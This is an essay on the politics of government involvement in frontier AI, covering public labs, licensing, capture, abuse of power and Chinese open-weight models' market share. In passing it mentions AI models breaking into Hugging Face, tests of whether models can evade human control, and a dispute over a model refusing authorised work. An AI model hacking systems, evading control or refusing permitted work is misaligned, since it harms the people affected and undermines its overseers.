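Britain has a smaller market and no frontier AI law, so it relies on the expertise it has funded at the AI Security Institute. Developers let the institute test their models partly because its staff find problems that the companies want to know about. This gives Britain influence, but only until a developer loses interest or another government objects. The Commons committee's bill would let the institute remain an expert adviser while a separate regulator demanded access to models and stopped unsafe releases. That regulator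 would need the institute's skills from its first day to judge whether developers' safety claims were true.

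## How does each side answer the charge that government intervention backfires?

Critics of government action on AI often say that officials would make things worse through public laboratories, licences or both. Most of these critics still want the government to do something, so their own proposals may be open to the same charge.

Matt Perault, who leads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants public money but no burdens on model development. In *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (2025), he asks the government to help start-ups with computing power, data and contracts, and to punish harmful uses of AI. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality* (2026), worry more about a rushed Manhattan Project. They want light rules now and heavy spending on the government's ability to regulate later.

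Sitaraman and Pascal want both public AI and regulation, as does Senator Sanders. Adam Thierer rejects both state ownership and licensing in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

### Five ways to fail

| How government action could fail | Does this count against building AI? | Does it count against regulating AI? |
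|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Yes, especially if a public laboratory replaces private ones | Yes, especially if the rules are hard to change |
| Capture by industry | Yes, because companies lobby for subsidies and contracts | Yes, because rules can keep out new competitors |
| Abuse of power | Yes, most of all for a single national project | Yes for a power to block models, much less for disclosure |
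| Speeding up a race | Yes for a project that aims to be first, little for public compute | Little for domestic safety rules, more for export controls |
| Driving users or developers abroad | Only if foreigners distrust AI that the government controls | Yes for sudden or very strict rules |

Lawmakers often write rules for a technology that is about to change. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made irrelevant. They also criticise SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, for covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still have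 failed to cover a leading model.

A public laboratory could make a similar mistake by betting on the wrong technical approach. Taxpayers would lose money, but everyone could still use private companies' models unless the laboratory had replaced those companies, in which case the whole country would fall behind. A bad rule also affects every company at once, though an agency can correct a threshold more quickly than a laboratory can make up lost years.

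In February 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) uses such doubts to argue against the commentator Ezra Klein's proposal for a "public option", a government-built model that would compete with private ones. The argument is fair, although Pew asked about regulation, and people might trust officials more, or less, to build a model.

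Thierer's best authority on capture is the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and prices. He concluded that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and worked with Congress to do it.

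David Sacks thinks the same would happen in AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called a proposed review body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) records both remarks. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks also asked why companies need the government's approval to slow down. Supporters of regulation would answer that competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone.

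Kahn's board could protect airlines by setting prices and keeping competitors off their routes. An AI safety regulator would not control prices, but slow or expensive approvals could still keep newcomers out. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* points out that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated rule, while a start-up can't. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that spend $1 billion on AI.

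Public spending is just as open to capture as regulation. The start-ups that would get computing vouchers and easier contracts under Perault's plan are the kind a16z invests in. The plan might still be good for the country, but a16z can't treat Anthropic's interest in regulation as disqualifying while overlooking its own interest in subsidies.

Thierer gives one example of the government abusing its power as an owner and one as a regulator. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about the president. A person who fears such abuse therefore has reason to be wary of both roles.

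According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks said in November that he expects Democrats to create a federal AI department that refuses to approve models until companies remove whatever officials call disinformation. How easily officials could do that depends on the legal test for blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would let them block a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which would be hard to use for censorship. The SAFE AI Act has a looser test, which would let them block unacceptably dangerous models.

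Sacks was less worried in June, when the administration he used to work for restricted Fable 5 without publishing a standard. The next day he said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Anyone who opposes a Democratic licensing agency because officials would abuse their discretion should also object when a Republican commerce secretary uses more discretion with less explanation.

The charge that government intervention speeds up an AI race applies mainly to a project that aims to reach AGI first. Opponents of regulation usually argue instead that rules would make America lose the race. But American safety policy could make China race harder if companies combine warnings about dangerous AI with calls to keep chips from China. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing may then see every safety standard as a way to shut it out. Testing requirements that apply only within the United States would give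 Beijing much less reason to think so.

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much technology policy, fears that with too much regulation "industry moves somewhere else", and the R Street Institute quotes him with approval. A company that moved abroad would still have to follow American rules on what it sells in the United States, but it might escape rules on how it trains models. The risk that companies will leave is therefore a stronger objection to a pause or a ban than to testing before release.

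### Money without rules

People who want a programme but oppose regulation reply that government spending, unlike a veto, gives people more options. The public computing and data that Perault proposes would let more companies compete, while a16z argues that rules on development would leave consumers with fewer models to choose from. The reply also answers the charge of government incompetence, at least for small programmes, because a failed research grant wastes some money, whereas a bad licensing decision blocks a product that people might have wanted.

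The reply works for grants, public data and computing vouchers. It doesn't work for the project that the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024, because giving the government priority for chips would leave fewer for everybody else. It also depends on every new option being a gain, but if a model might break into other people's computers, stopping its release protects people who never chose to use it.

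a16z accepts more regulation than its slogan suggests. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would require developers of all but the less powerful base models to disclose basic facts, such as who built a model and what it is for. It also suggests that a federal office test whether models can help with chemical or biological attacks or evade human control, so that policy is based on evidence instead of headlines. But it gives nobody the power to stop a model that fails. If the tests showed that a model could escape its developers' control, the government would have to rely on the company to act.

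Supporters of a programme also reply that wartime projects worked. Perault cites the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Pentagon's creation of the internet. These projects did succeed, but a list of successes doesn't show how often such projects fail, and federal energy research after 1973 did much worse. Building an atomic bomb quickly is also little evidence that officials can run dangerous work safely, as the history of the weapons plants shows.

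The economist Sebastien Laye offers a better precedent in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), where he proposes a partnership like the one that produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year. He was responding to a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered the government's role in advanced AI. They doubted that the state could run a Cold War-style project, because the best researchers work for private companies, but they thought it could help those companies resist foreign spies.

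Laye's precedent, Operation Warp Speed, supports regulation as well as spending. The government sped up production by paying for vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they would work, which removed much of the companies' financial risk. The Food and Drug Administration still had to authorise each vaccine, and it asked for a median of two months of safety data after volunteers' final doses. Someone who cites Warp Speed as a reason to spend on AI can't consistently claim that a safety check necessarily ruins an urgent programme.

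### Rules without a national project

Winter and Bullock expect critics to say that intervention will backfire because a regulator given new powers will imagine problems to use them on. They reply that most of what they propose is hard to abuse. They want companies to report on their most powerful models, legal protection for employees who report dangers, better government testing and easier hiring of experts. To show how light such duties can be, they cite a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which they say would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

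That reply is convincing for information-gathering, since an official who receives a test report has less power than one who can refuse a licence. It also helps answer the charge of incompetence, because the government would learn about models before having to make difficult decisions about them. Winter and Bullock compare Aschenbrenner's predicted national project to a student staying up all night before an exam. They think an unprepared government is more likely to intervene clumsily, so refusing to build expertise could itself backfire.

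Winter and Bullock's answer on abuse of power is weaker. They rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous regulators, but the White House may be the source of the abuse. They recognise this problem in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where officials used or threatened to use powers that a government might need in a real emergency. They admit that nobody has a complete solution, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list.

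They do suggest one safeguard, letting the government use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Congress would have to protect companies that build such systems. In September the appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could exclude a company partly because its model might refuse authorised work. A developer that trained its model to refuse unlawful orders might fear the same treatment if it and officials disagreed about what the law allows.

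Supporters of regulation also say that paying for tests, safety research and public compute doesn't create a race or a state monopoly. That is true of bodies like CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which doesn't compete with the companies or try to train a better model than China's. It is less certain when an intelligence agency does the testing. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The June order made the same agency's director responsible for classifying new models. An agency that tests models partly to find new weapons could easily contribute to a race.

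A public computing cluster that lets university researchers study existing models does not threaten Beijing, but one large enough to train the most advanced models could become the start of a national project if a later president changed its purpose. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting how much of the cluster any one project may use.

Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend "almost unlimited" money on preparation. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be worthwhile, given how much is at stake. This holds only if the measure does no harm in the other 95% of cases. The same reasoning could justify almost any spending that promised some benefit, including Aschenbrenner's national project. Winter and Bullock exclude measures that might do harm, so their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about harm, which the arithmetic can't settle.

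Winter and Bullock also leave open when preparation should give way to strict rules. They mention rules that take effect automatically after a specified event, which would help because officials could agree on the trigger before a crisis. They wrote in April, three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and did not specify whether an incident like that should trigger strict rules.

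### Both at once

People who want both public AI and regulation have good answers to two of the charges. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to give government skills and independence from suppliers. Both would make regulators more competent and harder to capture, even if the public system were modest and ran alongside private ones.

The objection that government would abuse its power is harder to answer. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on outside scrutiny, but the same government would own some models and have power over their competitors. Supporters of both policies haven't answered the objection unless they also separate ownership from regulation and apply the same law to public and private models.

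Sanders also needs to reconcile two of his bills. Ma reports that when Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies, he said the public fund would become more valuable if they kept growing quickly. Three months later he introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI. He could support both bills, since a public owner might accept lower profits in return for safety. But he can't promise voters both large payments from fast growth and a halt to the work that investors expect to produce that growth.

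### Neither

Thierer's position is the most consistent of the four, because he distrusts officials in both roles. He thinks markets discover which technologies work through repeated trial and failure, and that officials would replace this with political choices about which companies and ideas to support. He notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. He also thinks political control would threaten free expression, since people increasingly use AI to find and produce information. He would address problems with broad taxes and general rules that apply to every industry.

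He weakens the argument by treating many policies as one. In his account, nationalisation includes small shareholdings and profit-sharing, and leads to licensing and extensive reviews. This makes it easy to treat the failures of state-owned companies as an argument against safety tests. But inspectors can check a model for dangerous hacking skills without choosing which start-ups deserve investment.

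Thierer also needs a strong federal government to stop states from passing conflicting AI laws. In testimony to Congress in 2025, he warned that such laws would create a "regulatory cacophony" and hold back AI across the country. Congress would have to override the states, which is a large central decision about the future of a technology. Winter and Bullock object that doing this without federal rules would leave almost no rules in place. The Senate agreed with the critics in 2025, voting 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

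Thierer's position is hardest to defend for a model that could cause a disaster. Winter and Bullock observe that hardly anyone, even among those who regret the overregulation of nuclear power, would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. If AI becomes comparably dangerous, taxes and laws that punish harm afterwards will not be enough. Thierer could answer that AI isn't like a nuclear weapon, and he would be right about most of its uses. But his case would then depend on a forecast of how dangerous AI will become, as the case for licensing does.

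Some people who distrust government hope private bodies could check AI companies instead. Winter and Bullock reply that the main proposals of this kind still need a capable government office to decide which private inspectors are competent and remove the bad ones.

In 2026 Congress passed no law on frontier AI, yet the administration still took a model off the market. Someone who wants neither a national programme nor regulation therefore also needs new legislation, to restrain the president. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, a fuller version of Thierer's position, calls on Congress to reject government shareholdings in AI companies and to clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers.

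### Did warnings about AI lead to calls for state control?

In June 2026, Sacks blamed AI executives for the popularity of Sanders's ownership plan, writing that "now the chickens are coming home to roost". He opposed the plan but said he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax".

His complaint was mainly about jobs. He said Amodei's and Altman's predictions of massive job losses had already damaged public trust, though both men had begun to withdraw them. Alex Karp of Palantir made a similar argument the same week. According to Lichtenberg, he criticised companies that cite AI when they dismiss workers for other reasons, and said they might as well sign up for Sanders's manifesto. Futurism reported that in March he had predicted that companies which threatened white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military would bring nationalisation on themselves.

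People may have been reacting to job losses as much as to executives' predictions. Technology companies had cut more than 142,000 jobs in 2026 by early June, and employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% from its 2024 peak. Neither Sacks nor Karp offered evidence, such as a poll, that separated the effect of the warnings from that of the layoffs.

There is better evidence that warnings about disasters help people who want state control. Ackerman's case for taking over the companies starts from the claim that AI is a weapon of mass destruction. The Cairo Review argues that when Anthropic decided Mythos was too dangerous for general release, it accepted the main premise behind state control, that some models can't be ordinary products. Thierer says talk of nationalisation revived after that decision. These examples show that warnings gave advocates an argument,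 but not how many people they persuaded.

People in AI safety had made the same accusation against themselves in November 2024, after the U.S.-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supported much AI safety work. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant blamed the movement for being careless and self-important. Aschenbrenner had learned from people in it and then told a wide audience that America must build superintelligence first. Another participant thought that anyone who spent years saying AGI was near and immensely powerful should have expected some listeners to want it.

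Others disagreed, saying that most of the movement opposed an arms race and that keeping quiet would not have hidden the power of AI once people could see it working. One thought the movement's support for limits on chip exports to China had done more to set the two countries against each other.

The commission reported five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, so the timing fits the accusation. But the commission justified its proposal by pointing to China, and nobody in the discussion showed that its members had relied on him. Michael Kuiken's answer to Axios about losing control of AGI supports the worry, because he had heard the warning and treated the danger as something to manage along the way.

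Officials' later behaviour suggests that capable models influenced them more than warnings did. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration reconsidered only after a new frontier model appeared in 2026. It then chose a voluntary review and, ten days later, an export restriction. The warnings may have encouraged a militarised race, but Congress still has not funded the national project that critics feared, two years after the commission's report called for it.

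### Did American restrictions help Chinese AI?

The restriction on Fable 5 gave foreign customers a reason to worry about relying on American companies. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that within days Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was advertising this advantage, and that its shares rose by more than 30% in one day. Z.ai had also just released a strong new model, so the restriction may not have been the only cause of the rise.

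The US government soon gave customers another reason to worry. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge* reported that OpenAI had agreed to let officials approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

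Most figures people cite come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. These figures count tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. The Fable 5 order came on 12 June.

| Measure | Before the order | Around or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of US business tokens on OpenRouter | 4.5% in early 2025, at least 30% every week from 8 February 2026 | Weekly peak of 46% by mid-2026 in one count, about 60% in July in another |
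| Combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | 55% in January 2026 | 33% in June |
| Businesses using platforms that offer open models, among Ramp customers that pay for AI | 4.5% in January 2026 | 6.1% in July |

The first row comes from Forkast's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). They use different counts, so the apparent jump from 46% to 60% may partly reflect the difference in method. Either way, most of the growth came before the order. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 in July.

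Price is the simplest explanation. In June, V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50. If developers bought 60% of their tokens at DeepSeek's price and 40% at Fable 5's, DeepSeek would receive only about 9% of the money. The real gap is smaller because most American models cost less than Fable 5, but a large share of tokens can still be a small share of spending.

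Spending records support the same conclusion. Ramp, a company that handles businesses' payments, found that Anthropic's share of businesses grew more than any other AI supplier's in July, the month after the shutdown, and reached 43.5%. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, so most of them could have carried on without it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that open models had not yet reduced spending on Anthropic or OpenAI.

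These records mostly cover American businesses, while the order was aimed at foreigners. Any lasting damage would more likely appear in the choices of foreign governments and companies, which may take years to change suppliers. So Khan's prediction is plausible, but the figures neither confirm nor refute it. Chinese open models may also not always be available as an alternative. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects that China won't want models like Mythos to be open if they are risky.

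Even if restrictions drive customers away, that is mainly an argument against sudden and unexplained restrictions. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consulting firm, said that companies and governments would look for alternatives until Washington explained its criteria for approving models. Published rules would explain them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in the online magazine Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition. During a long compulsory pause, however, customers could still switch to Chinese models, even though they would know exactly why American companies had stopped improving theirs.
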